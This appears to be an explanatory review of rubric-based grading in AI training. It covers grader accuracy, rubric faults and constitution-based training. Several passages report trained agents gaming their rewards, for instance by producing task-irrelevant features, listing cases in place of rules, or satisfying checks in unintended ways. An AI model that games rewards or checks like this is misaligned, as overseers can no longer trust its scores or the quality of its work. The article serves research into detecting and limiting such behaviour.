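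A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), high-quality rubrics raised one grader's accuracy from 61.0 to 74.7 per cent, while low-quality ones lowered it to 49.3 per cent. Some of this difference follows from how the rubrics were selected, because the experimenters rated quality partly by whether a rubric separated the better answer from the worse one. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes two common faults in model-written rubrics: they add requirements that aren't in the task, and their criteria overlap, so the agent loses points several times for one mistake. The paper also marks some criteria as conditional, for example when a shopper should buy ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable.

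### How accurate are the graders?

On clearly worded criteria, the best language-model graders are about as accurate as people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human verdicts on whether a piece of work met a criterion. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 per cent, while people scored 94.5 per cent against the final labels. On records of coding agents at work, GPT-5.4 had 89.4 per cent and people 90.5 per cent. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6 per cent of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, so these figures do not measure how graders handle vague wording.

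The graders sometimes accepted part of a requirement as the whole, and sometimes demanded things that were not in the criterion. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model reduced random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 per cent of criteria across eight runs, but any mistake by such a stable grader is likely to recur throughout training, so the agent can learn to exploit it.

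Recognition becomes difficult again when the agent produces more than text. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied investment-banking tasks whose results included spreadsheets and presentations. A criterion may require that a spreadsheet's formulas carry a change from one sheet to another, which a plain-text copy does not show. The paper's grader, Gandalf, opens a copy of the files in the software the agent used. Its F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the best existing grader, and it cost a fifth as much.

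Some questions don't need a grader of this kind. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *RLAR* (2026), a model chooses or writes a reward tool for each question, such as a program that runs code or a reward model specialised for conversation. A Llama model trained this way averaged 41.7 across mathematics, code, translation and conversation, and 39.9 when GPT-5 scored every answer instead.

### What training does to a small error

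A grader's measured accuracy applies only to the answers it was tested on, and training changes the answers the model gives. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 82.9 per cent of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92.1 per cent.

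At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to accept. They then measured the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the agent's reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, and eventually most of its new credit was undeserved. The grading errors were ordinary, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating an implied point as stated. Both graders made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

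Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause more directly by planting a known error in the reward:

reward = ordinary grade + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a feature unrelated to the task, such as certain words or praise of itself. In six of eight experiments, the agent learned to produce the feature while the ordinary grade stalled or fell. It found the feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it, because early training then reinforced both together.

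Varying which criteria earn reward during training can limit the damage. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no criterion earned reward every time. They checked the results with a stronger grader not used in training. Late in training on science questions, agents averaged 57.4 per cent when the system ignored about half the criteria and 50.4 per cent when it used them all. Both agents still got worse after an early peak, by 16.4 and 21.5 points respectively.

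### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better grader can't penalise flaws that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

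The researchers found that 90.2 per cent of the weight in a sample of rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while 8.6 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The imbalance is consistent with the decline in quality, but the study did not test whether changing it would prevent the decline.

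Adding up the criteria also causes a problem. In the fridge example, the two lesser criteria together are worth as much as the essential one, so an answer that omits the cost of repair can earn the same reward as one that covers only that cost. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of substitution in medical advice. Training raised a small model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer suits the patient's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

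The incentive was visible before training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and graded them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the criteria so that each group gave a reward only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the wording. Their full method also cancels a group's reward if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. With the full method, the score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

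Results differed in other subjects. Two models compared the trained and untrained agents' work without a rubric. On writing, both almost always preferred the trained agent's work. On science, one preferred the trained agent's work in about 99 per cent of pairs, while the other preferred the untrained agent's in 90 per cent. This disagreement makes a model's overall preference a doubtful measure of quality too. In medicine, the physicians' criteria are better evidence of harm, although a model applied them.

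### Training from written principles

Some documents set out general principles instead of criteria for one question. The AI company Anthropic describes an early method for training its model, Claude, with a list of such principles. In the first phase, Claude used the principles to criticise and revise its own answers. In the second, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human feedback in reinforcement learning.

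In January 2026, Anthropic published a longer document, which it calls a constitution, that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. Anthropic cautions that the results may not always match the text.

Examples that explain why an action is right can teach a model more than examples checked only for the final action. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act harmfully in a fictional dilemma. A model had checked that every example avoided the harmful action, yet the rate of harmful behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained good reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3 per cent. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples, without using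 a reward, so they do not show that the same explanations would make a better rubric.

### Does a capable reader make prose enough?

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, made the optimistic case in a March 2026 talk, speaking for himself. He argued that models know what our words mean, so a writer does not have to define every term or settle every borderline case. The near-human accuracy of the best graders and the strong grader's steady error rate during training support his argument.

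A stricter check can also remove a specific loophole. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models to infer general rules from examples. One model's check accepted a list of the individual cases in place of a rule, and that model increasingly gave such lists. The other model's check renamed the objects so that only a real rule would pass, and that model did not develop the habit.

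The pessimistic view is that optimisation will exploit any gap in the prose or the grader. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every leading model tested sometimes satisfied a check in a way its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of this behaviour by 32 to 170 per cent in four pairs of models. Telling models not to exploit the check reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

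These results are compatible with Carlsmith's point about language. A model may understand exactly what a criterion means and still learn to give answers that meet only its wording, because the reward depends on what the grader accepts. Better graders reduce this problem, but they don't add criteria that were left out.

One partial solution is to let the grader use judgement beyond the list. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the grader judge the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss, slightly more than grouping the criteria did. But this gives up some of the rubric's main advantage, because the designer can no longer tell from a single score which criteria earned the reward.
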